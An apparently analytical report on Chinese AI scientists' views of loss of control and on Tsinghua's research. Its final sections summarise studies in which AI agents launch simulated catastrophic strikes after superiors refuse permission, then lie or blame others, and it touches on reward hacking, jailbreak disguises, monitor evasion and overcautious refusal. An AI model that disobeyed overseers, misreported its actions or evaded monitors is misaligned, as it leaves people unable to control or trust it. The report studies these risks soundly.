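Zhang went further than the joint statements by expecting research institutes, as well as companies and national foundations, to fund research on AI risk. By his standard, if AIR spent 30 million yuan on large models, it should put at least 3 million into this research. This could include policy studies as well as technical work on interpretability and safer design.

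### Yao: no guarantee

When Yao discussed AI safety with Russell in Beijing on 10 June 2023, he seemed more afraid of people than of machines. He said that people need to solve their own problems before they consider how to control AI, according to Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023). He thought it more accurate to say that a machine's owners, rather than the machine itself, might try to change how people behave, with their intention hidden inside a complicated program. He wanted countries to agree on how to govern AI before anyone built AGI and before an arms race began.

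At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Yao said that AI had made data security a hundred times harder to manage. He also cited Alan Turing as saying that nobody can predict what machines will do once they have enough computing power. That September, TIME's *Andrew Yao* (2024) described him as vocal about future systems that might carry out cyberattacks on their own or help create weapons of mass destruction. These dangers match two of the Beijing red lines, so the profile may reflect what Yao signed more than what he would emphasise himself.

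Yao's clearest remarks date from July 2025, when he said in Shanghai that AGI was arriving faster than people had expected. He said this made safety more important because AI safety lacks the theoretical guarantees found in traditional algorithm design (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). He added that several experts thought AGI might become smarter than people and hard to control. He attributed this view to others, although he had co-written a scientific paper that makes a similar claim. Jin quotes nothing from him about deception, a main subject of the statement Yao had just signed.

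In Yao's field, a theoretical guarantee is a mathematical proof. It can show that a sorting program will put every possible list in order, including lists nobody has tried, or that anyone who breaks a certain code could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard. Yao has spent much of his career on such proofs. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model, so testers can try a million requests and still not be certain how it will answer the next one. Yao called the governance of AI safety a long-term project, according to GMT8 Press' *The AGI era is coming faster than we imagine* (2025), so he apparently expects the search for such proofs to take time.

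### Two routes to a guarantee

Yao didn't say in Shanghai how to obtain such a guarantee. Russell, his partner in the dialogues, has a proposal called the assistance game. He starts from the story of King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. A machine with a fixed goal may likewise achieve it in a way that nobody wanted. Russell would therefore have the machine serve people's interests while remaining uncertain what they are, as he explained in a talk at the University of Oxford summarised in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*.

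The game has at least two players, a person and a machine. The machine's score depends on how well things turn out for the person. Only the person knows what counts as a good result, so the machine starts with probabilities for what that might be and revises them as it observes the person's actions. If the person reaches for the off switch, that suggests the machine is about to do something unwelcome.

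Suppose an agent is thinking of deleting a folder of old files. It believes with probability 0.6 that the owner wants the folder gone, which would make the deletion worth +10. With probability 0.4 the owner still needs the files, and deleting them would be worth −20. The agent has three options:

- Delete the folder without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switch itself off: 0.
- Let the owner decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6, because an informed owner will allow a good deletion and stop a bad one.

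The agent does best by asking, and it has no reason to resist being stopped. Asking is still better when the agent is more confident. If it is 90% sure that the owner wants the files gone, deleting them is worth 7 on average and asking is worth 9. Asking gains it nothing only when it is 100% sure, so Russell's machine is safe because it is unsure. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell said he thought one could prove, under certain assumptions, that people will be happy with what such machines do.

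Much depends on those assumptions, including how good the owner's judgment is. If the owner gives the wrong answer more than about 18% of the time, whichever answer is right, the agent that is 90% sure does better by deleting the files without asking. A very capable machine might well estimate that people err that often. Developers also don't give today's language models an explicit set of probabilities about what their user wants. They train them on text and on people's ratings of their answers.

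The other route is provable safety, which applies engineering standards to AI. In the conversation with Yao, Russell pointed out that engineers can explain how an aeroplane's shape and engines keep it in the air, while nobody can connect what happens inside a language model to how it behaves. To prove a system safe, researchers would specify the required behaviour and describe the system's surroundings, both in mathematical terms. They would then prove that the system behaves as required in every situation the description allows. A monitor would stop the running system if its real surroundings no longer matched the description.

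Provable guarantees could work for a warehouse robot that must never exceed a certain speed within two metres of a person, if its sensors detect people reliably. They are much harder to get for a rule such as "never mislead a regulator", because nobody knows how to write that as a formula. Engineers will therefore probably be able to prove things about a power station's controls long before they can prove that a model is honest. Dawn Song of Berkeley also argued for provable guarantees at the July 2024 forum, after warning that existing alignment methods break easily under attack.

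### Other senior scientists

Plenty of other senior Chinese scientists worry about control. They disagree about how soon it could fail and what to do about it.

Zhang Bo, who helped to found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of robots. They had expected this to happen only when the machines became about as intelligent as humans, he said, but it happened while the machines were still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are hard to steer, which is a much weaker claim than that a system has escaped. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* translates this and many similar remarks. Chinese writers have no established definition of "loss of control" and tend to apply the term to any shortfall in control, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) from Tsinghua's Center for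 International Security and Strategy (CISS).

Zhang Bo also believes that a machine can't be truly intelligent unless people give it some freedom, so complete control isn't possible. Yao's complaint is more hopeful, because theorists might still find the guarantees he says are missing. Zhang Bo has a commercial interest in the subject as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems.

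Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory, gave a broader list of risks at the July 2024 forum, including technical flaws, dangers that come with progress and ethical problems that can arise even from proper use. He proposed more interpretable models, control over their values and technical standards. Zhou Bowen named loss of control explicitly and proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety and capability should improve at the same rate. He also runs one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China. However, Logogram expresses doubt that his laboratory trained its "safe by design" model very differently from others.

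Huang Tiejun, chairman of BAAI, wrote about machines surpassing the human brain as early as 2015 and expects AGI in about 2045. He once called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development, which is more than Zhang or the joint statements recommend. But he doubted this would happen, and Logogram's author notes that BAAI itself has not produced much safety research.

Zhang Hongjiang, who co-chaired the Beijing dialogue, has a less clear position. In December 2025 he described AGI as an achievable goal and warned that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor, according to zhangxinyue (2025). Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that July of losing control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, Concordia AI reported.

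Compared with these men, Zhang Ya-Qin stands out for his detailed proposals, while Yao stands out for how little he speculates.

### An American way of seeing the risk?

Some people in China suspect that talk of human extinction serves American companies. Dong Ting makes the case most clearly in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), an essay that CISS republished from China Daily. Dong asks why countries sign declarations about a threat to human survival and then go straight back to competing. The essay argues that nobody can show which danger from AI is the greatest, whereas a nuclear weapon's blast and fallout can be measured, so each country and company promotes the danger that suits it. In Dong's view, when Americans talk of existential risk from frontier models, they direct attention to Silicon Valley and make its companies look like both the source of the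 danger and essential partners in controlling it. Dong's opening example is the speech Hinton gave in Shanghai in July 2025, on the visit that Yao had arranged.

Governments that fear frontier models will ask the companies that build them for advice on the rules. The Beijing and Venice signatories also wanted to make access to markets depend on a common safety standard. Whoever wrote that standard could use it to keep foreign competitors out, so Chinese developers would be right to ask who would write it.

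Song-Chun Zhu, another prominent AI scientist, made a related complaint in January 2025, calling the race for general AI a struggle to control the narrative, according to *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Zhu wants China to stop following the American focus on large language models and to try other approaches, such as modelling human cognition. He is at most a partial ally of Dong's, because he objects to American research strategy.

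There are several replies. Huang was thinking about superhuman machines seven years before ChatGPT, and he and many of his colleagues warn Chinese audiences in Chinese. Tsinghua I-AIIG (2026) reported that two prominent Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined Western scientists in Washington in April 2026 to warn of existential risk. CISS has also published the opposite impression to Dong's. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a participant in U.S.-China talks says that many experts on both sides have similar concerns, whatever their politics.

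Chinese and Western researchers also share some slogans. Dong describes "AI safety is a global public good" as China's challenge to Western dominance, but Yao and Zhang had already signed a statement in Venice with Bengio and Russell that had almost exactly that title.

A warning can be useful to an American company and still be true. A laboratory in Beijing can test for itself whether a Chinese model deceives its overseers. Dong accepts that technical research and safeguards are essential however one defines the risk. The disagreement with the IDAIS signatories is mainly about institutions, since Dong would let different systems of regulation compete instead of seeking a single global agreement. That seems sensible for privacy, where a country's bad rules harm mostly its own people, but it is riskier for loss of control, because a system that copies itself over the internet won't stay in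 the country that allowed it.

### Warning and building

Faced with the tension between warning about AI and building it, Zhang says scientists and entrepreneurs should "simultaneously develop and govern". In early 2026 he said that in about ten years people might work only two days a week without earning less (World Internet Conference, 2026). Jin reports that Yao is also optimistic, saying that people everywhere can enjoy a better life as long as safety governance is done well.

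It is consistent to want a technology and fear it. But pursuing capability and safety "simultaneously" is no guide when the two conflict, for instance when a company could release a model now or spend six months finding out whether it deceives its testers. Zhou's 45-degree law implies that capability should wait if safety has fallen behind, but nobody knows how to measure safety well enough to apply the law.

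Others have spoken more directly about slowing down. Huang signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Two years later he said the right response to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, but he did not take back his support for the pause. In February 2026 Zeng told People's Daily (2026) that it was better to slow down slightly and make safety solid than to rush humanity into irreversible danger. He doubted that the usual method of training on human feedback would work for superintelligence. People's Daily is the Communist Party's newspaper, so by then a scientist could evidently say this in public.

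Zhang did not ask for a general slowdown in his 2024 proposals or his 2025 editorial, which he ended by urging China to compete. But the red lines that he and Yao signed would stop some work altogether. A company whose model could improve itself without human help would have to stop, however close its competitors were. This is stricter than a six-month pause, but it takes effect only if someone discovers that the model has crossed the line.

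## What does Zhang's institute work on, and how much of it is safety research?

Most of AIR's research is on drugs, vehicles, robots, medical software and language models. Some of its work makes AI products more dependable, and one former faculty member became known for her work on privacy. Nothing in AIR's research pages, faculty profiles or recent newsletters points to a programme, group or post for research on loss of control.

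### Cars, robots and a simulated hospital

Tsinghua AIR's *Research* lists transport, healthcare and the internet of things (ordinary devices with sensors and a network connection) as the institute's three fields of application. The institute also wants breakthroughs in big data, "computational intelligence" and robotics, but it doesn't list safety in either group.

About 20 researchers now work at the institute. Li Hang, who signed the Beijing red lines as ByteDance's head of research, is now one of AIR's chief scientists, according to Tsinghua AIR. Zhang Hongjiang, who chaired the Beijing meeting with Bengio, is a visiting professor. So several senior people at the institute know the arguments for worrying about control of AI.

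The transport researchers work on self-driving and on cooperation between vehicles and roads, according to Tsinghua AIR's *AI+Transportation*. A camera on a lamp post may see a child whom a parked lorry hides from a car's camera. The software has to combine views from different places and slightly different moments. If the roadside picture arrives a tenth of a second late, a car travelling at 60 km/h has moved 1.7 metres. Researchers need recordings of real traffic to train and test such software, and Tsinghua AIR has released two collections, DAIR-V2X-Seq and RCooper. In June 2025 the institute also released an upgraded version of ApolloFM, an open-source driving system that runs in real cars. Tsinghua AIR (2025) reported in its newsletter that more than ten companies had signed up to use it.

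AIR's best-known medical project is Agent Hospital, from the team of its dean, Liu Yang. Language models play the doctors and the patients, from the first symptoms to the follow-up visit, and the artificial doctors improve with practice. According to AIR, a company that grew out of the institute began internal tests of 42 AI doctors in November 2024. In robotics, an AIR team beat 430 others in an international competition in October 2025, with the best results in all ten tasks.

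### DrugCLIP

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. To find candidates, chemists use docking software, which estimates how well a molecule fits the pocket. This takes seconds or minutes per molecule, which is too slow to screen hundreds of millions of molecules against thousands of proteins.

Lan Yanyan's team at AIR replaced most of that work with a comparison of numbers. *Deep contrastive learning enables genome-wide virtual screening* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes two neural networks. One turns a pocket into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a molecule, with a list of the same length. During training, the networks learn to produce similar lists for a pocket and a molecule that binds to it, and dissimilar lists for the pocket and molecules that bind elsewhere. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in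 space, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To screen a new protein, the team computes a list for its pocket and ranks the molecules by similarity. The team computes the molecules' lists only once and can reuse them for every protein.

The team had only about 40,000 laboratory structures that show a molecule bound to a protein, so it first trained on 5.5 million artificial examples. It made these by cutting short fragments out of proteins and treating each fragment as the molecule and its surroundings as the pocket. This works because the forces that hold a protein together are much the same as those that hold a drug in place. The team then finished the training on the real structures.

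With this system, the team compared 500 million molecules with more than 20,000 pockets in about 10,000 human proteins, or over 10 trillion pairs. This took 24 hours on one computer with eight graphics processors. Jia and colleagues contrast this with a docking project that needed two weeks and 10,000 processor cores to test a billion molecules on a single target. At that rate, 10 trillion pairs would take nearly 400 years.

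The laboratory results are good too. *Science* published the final version, *Deep contrastive learning enables genome-wide virtual screening* (2026), in January. For one protein, a transporter that some antidepressants act on, 15% of the molecules the team tested were hits, and 12 of them bound better than the antidepressant bupropion. For another, TRIP12, the team had no laboratory-determined structure and no known molecule to start from, but 17.5% of the molecules it tested were hits. A hit may still fail as a drug because it is toxic or never reaches the right organ.

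Zhang co-authored the DrugCLIP paper. He is also one of 13 authors of *Drugging the Undruggable* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on screening small fragments of molecules.

Neither paper is safety research, though the work is related to it. The signatories of the London statement that Tsinghua AIR published wanted to limit the most dangerous biological abilities and datasets to vetted users. AIR's database of potential drug molecules is open to everyone. That seems reasonable for a list of possible medicines, but a molecule that binds strongly to a human protein can also be a poison. The people who built DrugCLIP would be well qualified to measure how much such tools could help someone looking for a poison.

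### DAPO

DAPO is a method for training language models to reason. AIR and ByteDance released it, with the code and training data, in March 2025 through a joint laboratory called SIA-Lab. The paper's corresponding authors were Zhou Hao of AIR and Wang Mingxuan of ByteDance, and the University of Hong Kong also took part.

The researchers wanted to reproduce results that leading developers had published without fully explaining how they achieved them. They began with GRPO, an existing method of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The model answers each mathematics problem 16 times, and a program gives +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is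 −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training pushes the model strongly towards its few right answers.

Plain GRPO worked badly at first. As *DAPO* (2025) explains, the model's answers soon became nearly identical, so it stopped discovering new approaches. The researchers made four changes:

- **More room for unlikely words.** To keep training stable, GRPO stops encouraging a word once its probability has risen by 20% in one round. A word with a probability of 1% can therefore reach only 1.2%, while a word at 90% has no effective limit. DAPO raises the limit to 28%. Over ten rounds, the unlikely word could climb to 11.8% instead of 6.2%.
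- **No useless problems.** If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. DAPO discards such problems and samples others until the batch is full.
- **Equal weight for every word.** GRPO averages over each answer first, so a word in a long answer counts for less than a word in a short one. DAPO removes this difference, which lets the model learn more from long reasoning and discourages long stretches of gibberish.
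- **A gradual penalty for length.** The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) and reaches a full point at 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens would earn 0.5 instead of 1.

The researchers used the method to train a model with 32 billion parameters, then tested it on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The model scored 30 out of 100 with plain GRPO and 50 with DAPO. DeepSeek had scored 47 with the same starting model and twice as many training steps. The last change the researchers added, discarding useless problems, raised the score from 42 to 50, but it might have contributed less if they had added it first.

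Those scores are now out of date, but other researchers still use the method. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) reports that DAPO became unstable on large models that use only part of their network for each word, and describes a new way to choose problems that cuts the time per training step by more than half. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (August 2026) builds on DAPO's way of discarding useless problems.

DAPO does address one problem that safety researchers also study. Developers often train a model with a second model as the judge, and the first may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. DAPO avoids this by checking the final answer against a known solution, and it rewrites problems so that every answer is a whole number, which a program can check easily. This is a sensible solution for mathematics, but it doesn't help with training a model to be honest, because there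 is no answer key for honesty.

### Dependable products

Much of AIR's work is about safety in the ordinary engineering sense. For example, cars that share information with the road should have fewer accidents. The clearest figures come from a cooling system that AIR developed with the data-centre company GDS.

Reinforcement learning usually involves trial and error, which is risky in a data centre full of expensive servers. AIR used an offline form, in which the controller learns from records of past operation instead. AIR-DREAM Lab, an AIR group that also works on driving and robots, published a paper on the method, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. AIR reported that the controller ran safely for more than 2,000 hours in a large commercial data centre and saved 14–21% of the energy used for cooling.

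That is good evidence of the savings but weaker evidence about rare failures, because 2,000 hours is only about twelve weeks. A controller that caused one serious fault a year, on average, would still have about an 80% chance of completing such a trial without a serious fault.

Safe reinforcement learning is a more formal approach to the same kind of problem. The designer looks for the policy π (the rule by which the system chooses its actions) that maximises the expected reward *R*(π) while keeping a separate expected cost *C*(π) at or below a limit *d*.

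Suppose one cooling policy saves 21% of the energy but lets the servers overheat for three hours a year, while another saves 14% and lets them overheat for half an hour. If the operator allows one hour a year, only the second policy is acceptable, even though it saves less. Many algorithms find it by subtracting a penalty λ from a policy's score for each hour above the limit and adding λ for each hour below it. The first policy then scores 21 − 2λ and the second 14 + 0.5λ, so the second scores higher once λ is greater than 2.8. The algorithm keeps raising λ while the system exceeds the limit, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty.

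There is a decent argument that this could help people control general AI systems. Developers train general models with reinforcement learning too, and a limit that no amount of reward can outweigh is what one would want from a red line. For example, a company could limit how much money an agent spends or how many files it deletes.

But someone has to measure the harm, and nobody has an instrument that measures deception as a thermometer measures temperature. The cooling controller can't tamper with its thermometer, whereas an agent with full access to a computer may be able to edit the log of its actions. A limit on the average could also permit a policy with a small risk of disaster, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of overheating for 500 hours adds only half an hour to the expected overheating time. Some methods restrict the worst case instead, but the designer then needs to know which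 situations can arise. Safe reinforcement learning should therefore be useful where a separate system can measure the harm, but it offers much less protection against a model that hides what it is doing.

### Privacy and security

AIR's best-known specialist in this area was the Yang Liu who came from WeBank, not the dean of the same name. She worked on federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without giving one another their raw data. She helped to develop the "vertical" kind, in which the organisations hold different facts about the same people. For example, a bank with loan repayment records and a shop with purchase records can train one model on both. Tsinghua AIR (2023) reported that the Chinese edition of *MIT Technology Review* named her one of its innovators in privacy computing for 2022.

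Li Yuanchun is the only current researcher whose profile lists "reliable artificial intelligence" as an interest, alongside intelligent software and ubiquitous computing, though the award he received from a professional society in 2024 was for his work on running AI on phones and other devices.

AIR's deputy dean Liu Yunxin leads a state-funded project on standards for AI computing devices. According to AIR, the project covers the devices' performance, compatibility and *anquan*, which here probably means protection from attackers and faults. By the end of 2024, it had produced more than 20 academic papers and drafts of three national standards. The word "trustworthy" is as flexible as *anquan*. In March 2025, AIR helped publish a white paper on AI televisions, partly to encourage products that users can trust.

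All this work is useful, and some of it would matter for loss of control. For instance, it would be harder for an agent to copy itself out of a well-secured computer. But privacy methods don't reveal whether a model deceives its overseers.

### Loss of control

AIR's two newsletters for 2025 have 26 entries on research and industry, counting each event or result once, and none is about loss of control. The subject comes up only in reports of Zhang's travels and speeches. AIR mentions that he discussed the governance of advanced AI at a United Nations summit in July 2025, and that he spoke remotely at a round table on superintelligence at that year's World AI Conference. It reported the Venice dialogue under "academic exchange", in the same paragraph as a talk he gave for the charitable foundation of the phone maker Xiaomi.

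These entries are highlights, so they can't show what share of AIR's papers deals with safety. That would require a full list. Tsinghua AIR's *Recent Publications of AIR* (2022), posted in March 2022, lists 88 papers. AIR reported "more than 50" papers for June to December 2024 but didn't list them, and its 2025 newsletters don't give a total. No count is possible for 2025 or 2026.

There is no public sign of a programme, group or post at AIR dedicated to loss of control, but individual researchers may well work on it. Faculty profiles are short, and a doctoral student could write a paper on deception without appearing in a newsletter. AIR is less likely to have a funded group that it never mentions, because it publicises its laboratories, prizes and partnerships, and even the free flights that Cathay Pacific gives its researchers.

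The available information about recent recruits suggests other priorities. Cao Ting, whom AIR hired in the first half of 2025, works on running AI efficiently on small devices. The newsletters also name two prizewinning undergraduates who were about to start doctorates under Zhang. One had been working on robots and the other on combining AI with mechanics.

AIR's closest approach to alignment research is probably DeepSeek-GRM, which it developed with DeepSeek and Tsinghua's computer science department and announced in April 2025. DeepSeek-GRM is a general-purpose reward model, the kind of judge that DAPO avoided. Its judgments improve when it has more computing time for each one, and it beat some much larger models. A better judge makes fewer mistakes for another model to exploit, so this work counts as alignment under a broad definition. It also helps a company build a more capable product,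 and AIR presented it as an advance in general performance. The Shanghai signatories were worried about a different problem, which is whether a model that can tell it is being judged would behave differently when nobody is judging it.

### The defence from AIR's mission

Zhang founded AIR to bring AI into industry, and its success at that is arguably the right standard for judging it. A driving system that prevents accidents may save lives long before anyone has a theory of deceptive AI, and other Tsinghua units, including Yao's, are better placed to develop such a theory.

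This defence works well for the drug and transport groups but less well for the language-model researchers. AIR and ByteDance set up SIA-Lab in October 2024 to develop "more general and scalable" intelligent systems, and in its first year the laboratory produced a new kind of language model, an agent for very long texts, and DAPO. Another AIR project trains groups of agents to operate software together. AIR and the games company Shanda have explored agents that could "evolve" by themselves as people do. These are early versions of the systems that Zhang warns about. A company that uses them will want to know whether it can stop them, so AIR would be serving industry by researching control.

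The defence also conflicts with Zhang's request for 10%, because he addressed it to research institutes as well as companies. Companies choose the subjects of only some of AIR's projects. With support from Xiaomi's foundation, AIR ran nearly 20 projects of its own, in areas including communications, robots and language-model agents, and it could have made one of them about control.

AIR could build safety research on its existing work. With DAPO's code and data, a doctoral student could train a model on problems whose automatic checker has a deliberate flaw, then see whether the model exploits the flaw and whether it admits to doing so. Agent Hospital raises a harder problem, because its AI doctors are meant to improve with practice and the Beijing red lines require a person to approve any self-improvement. Researchers at AIR could work out what that person would need to see before approving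 the next version.

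## What safety research has grown up around Andrew Yao?

Researchers at Yao's three institutions have published at least one substantial study of loss of control, in which AI agents disobeyed direct orders and lied about what they had done. An assistant professor at the College of AI has helped develop a way of training models to refuse dangerous requests. Yao isn't an author of either paper. In July 2026 Tsinghua opened a hub for AI safety, which could support this sort of work permanently.

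### The Qingzhi hub

On 21 July 2026, Tsinghua University reported the launch of the Qingzhi AI Security Hub (清智人工智能安全枢纽), together with an international symposium on AI safety. According to a news aggregator's summary, the hub opened on 15 July and will work on alignment, evaluation, interpretability and the modelling of control risks. The summary also mentions a shared workspace, visiting scholars and training for young researchers.

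"Security" in the hub's name translates *anquan*, which can also mean "safety". The research areas make it fairly clear that the hub's concern isn't just filtering chatbot output or protecting data, since that work would have little need for interpretability. "Modelling control risks" presumably means working out how people could lose control of a system, and how likely that is. For example, if a monitor catches 90% of an agent's forbidden actions and the agent makes 20 attempts, the chance that the monitor catches all of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The chance would be even smaller if the agent learned from its failures.

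It isn't certain that the hub belongs to Yao, because Tsinghua's headline doesn't name a department. The second character of "Qingzhi", 智, is also the last character of Yao's name, but it may just refer to AI, since it means "intelligence" and is part of the Chinese word for AI. The College of AI would be a natural partner for the hub, since it plans to work on "AI safety theory".

A shared workspace and a few visitors may be worth more than the little they cost. Students who care about loss of control are probably scattered over several departments, each with a supervisor who works on something else. But large experiments would need more money, and Tsinghua's headline doesn't include a budget.

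### Agents under pressure

The most relevant research predates the hub. *Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would do something catastrophic that nobody had asked for, and whether they would lie about it afterwards. The four researchers list affiliations with IIIS, the College of AI and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which links the study to everything Yao runs. The last-named author, Wei Xu, signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai in July 2025, the same month the study appeared in the proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

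The researchers start by noting that developers want models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and that these aims can conflict. An agent whose task is to win a war may treat a nuclear strike as the most helpful thing it can do. If someone then asks what happened, an honest answer may also interfere with the task.

Two of the four scenarios involve nuclear and radiological dangers in war, and the other two involve chemical and biological dangers in laboratories. In each pair, the agent is trying to gain something in one scenario and prevent a loss in the other. All names and places are fictional.

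In each round of a simulation, a second language model describes the situation, the agent chooses an action from a fixed set of categories, and the second model reports what happens next. One category is catastrophic. The second model keeps raising the pressure and prevents the agent from fully completing its task by harmless means. The agent has full authority to act, but its instructions encourage it to ask permission before doing anything catastrophic. If it asks, the answer is always no. The simulation ends when the agent takes the catastrophic action or runs out of rounds.

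The researchers then took cases in which an agent had acted without asking, and confronted it with an inquiry that might have unpleasant consequences. The agent could admit what it had done, deny it, answer vaguely or blame somebody else.

They ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models, an average of 300 for each model in each scenario.

### Disobedience and lies

Most of the models took the catastrophic action in at least some simulations, at rates from 13% to 99%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, always refused in the war scenarios. Agents that acted usually did so early, within ten rounds in 71.8% of cases. Some models never asked permission first, while others asked up to 80% of the time.

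In further tests, agents went ahead after a superior had explicitly refused permission, or after the researchers had withdrawn their authority to decide. This result bears most directly on loss of control. Xu and colleagues conclude that rules written in ordinary language can't be relied on to restrain an agent, and they recommend keeping dangerous actions physically out of its reach. In their illustration, the agent has a button marked for nuclear launch that isn't connected to anything, and a person watches from behind.

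Among ordinary models, those that reasoned better took the catastrophic action less often, but models trained to reason at length before answering, like OpenAI's o1, took it unusually often. Models with stronger reasoning were also more likely to ignore a superior's refusal. These trends come from only a dozen models, so two or three different ones could have changed them.

Xu and colleagues give an overall deception rate of 91.3%, which is almost certainly the share of model-scenario combinations in which the model lied at least once. It can't be the share of simulations in which agents lied, because the averages for the four scenarios are between 19.8% and 53.9%. Twelve models and four scenarios make 48 combinations, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never acted in the two war scenarios and so had nothing to lie about, which leaves 46. If models lied at least once in 42 of the 46, the result is 91.3%.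 The other percentages fit too. The model used all three kinds of deception in 35 combinations (76.1%), and blaming somebody else was the most common kind in 28 (60.9%).

These rates also cover only agents that had already acted without asking. If a model acts without asking in 20% of simulations and lies about it in half of those, it lies in 10% of all simulations.

Agents lied more when they had been trying to gain something than when they had been trying to prevent a loss. In the war scenarios, the deception rates averaged 40.1% and 19.8% respectively. This may be because an agent that acts to avert a defeat has an excuse it can state openly, but the researchers didn't test that explanation. Adding the sentence "You should never forget your task" to the instructions multiplied the deception rate by between 1.41 and 4.60. This may be the study's most practical finding, because companies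 routinely tell agents to concentrate on the task.

### What a simulation can show

Xu and colleagues have many clear examples of agents launching a strike in a made-up war after a superior told them not to. One would be enough to show that nobody should rely on a verbal order to stop an agent in a real war.

With 300 simulations, a measured rate of 50% is accurate to within about six percentage points, but only for the scenario tested. The 14,400 simulations cover only four scenarios, so the percentages may not apply to others. The researchers say they designed the scenarios to explore how agents make decisions, not to predict real conflicts.

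The set-up also pushes agents towards disaster. The researchers say they didn't deliberately induce the catastrophic behaviour, and nobody told the agents to choose it. But a model trained on thousands of thrillers may expect a nuclear option to matter to the plot, especially when every harmless action falls short and every request for permission fails. It may treat the scenario as fiction and behave worse than it would in reality. A more capable model might recognise the test and behave better, so the results could err in either direction.

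The study also covers only one of the conditions for a catastrophe. People would first have to give an agent control of something that could cause one. Xu and colleagues assume that this remains a human decision, because they thought AI systems in early 2025 could not yet seize such control by hacking, though they note that this might change.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) had already described simulations in which language models acted for imaginary nations and escalated conflicts over 14 steps. Every model escalated to some degree, even in neutral scenarios where nothing had happened to start a conflict. Nuclear strikes were rare but did occur. Xu and colleagues mainly added orders that agents could disobey and an inquiry afterwards, which make their study about control as well as war.

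A later test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), had less alarming results. It put eight newer models through scenarios written by experts on nuclear policy. The models almost never used nuclear weapons, though they threatened to far more often. The choice of country affected their decisions more than sentences urging a nuclear strike did.

The newer models may simply be safer, but the scenarios differ too much to be sure. One set was written to examine nuclear policy, and the other to force a choice between the task and the rules. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* also found that a model often gave different answers to the same question, which supports Xu and colleagues' decision to repeat each scenario so many times. The obvious next step is to run the 2025 scenarios on 2026 models, which the new hub could do quickly because the researchers offer their code on request.

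### Reasoning before refusing

Yinpeng Dong, an assistant professor at the College of AI (not the essayist Dong Ting), works on a more common safety problem. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people can often get round the training by disguising what they want. *STAIR* (2025), by Yichi Zhang, Siyuan Zhang and colleagues, attributes this to the way models learn to refuse. Dong is one of the paper's corresponding authors. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to begin its answer with an apology whenever a request looks dangerous. If the disguise prevents that first reaction, the model usually goes on to help.

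STAIR is designed to make a model think about a request before deciding whether to answer. In the first stage, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote answers to 20,000 prompts as a series of titled steps followed by a final answer. Half the prompts were about safety and half were ordinary. The researchers then trained a smaller model to answer in the same form.

In the second stage, the smaller model generates its own training data using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to choose moves. It begins to reason about a prompt, tries several possible next steps and follows them through to final answers. It then scores each answer, and the score counts towards every step that led to it, so a step gets a high value if good answers tend to follow from it.

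The difficulty is how to score an answer that is helpful but dangerous. The researchers give each answer a mark for helpfulness, *H*, and another for safety, *S*, both between −1 and 1. They wanted every safe answer to score higher than every unsafe one. They also wanted helpfulness to raise the score of a safe answer and lower that of an unsafe one, since clear instructions for a crime are worse than muddled ones. After proving which formulas would behave properly, they chose the simplest:

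*R* = *S* × *H* + 2*S*

Suppose someone asks for help with a crime. A detailed answer might get 0.9 for helpfulness and −0.8 for safety, for a score of −2.32. A vague answer that is just as unsafe but gets −0.5 for helpfulness would score −1.2. A refusal that gets −0.5 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety would score 1.35. The formula always ranks safe answers above unsafe ones because it equals *S* × (*H* + 2), and *H* + 2 is never less than 1.

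It can still favour caution over usefulness. A perfectly safe but useless answer (*S* = 1, *H* = −1) scores 1, while a very useful answer with a safety mark of 0.3 scores 0.9. A model that gave low safety marks to ordinary medical questions, for example, could learn to avoid them.

The researchers next pair steps that have the same beginning but very different values, and train the model to prefer the better one. They repeat the search and the training three times, with each new version of the model producing the data for the next. The model scored 0.88 out of 1 for resisting disguised requests after three rounds, compared with 0.73 when they used all the prompts in a single round.

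They tested the method on two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2 with 7 billion. The Llama results show the usual problem with safety training. DPO is the standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and SACPO is a version designed to preserve helpfulness.

| Training added to Llama | Resistance to disguised requests (0 to 1) | Toxic prompts refused | Answers preferred to GPT-4's | School maths problems solved |
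|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 47.9% | 25.6% | 85.6% |
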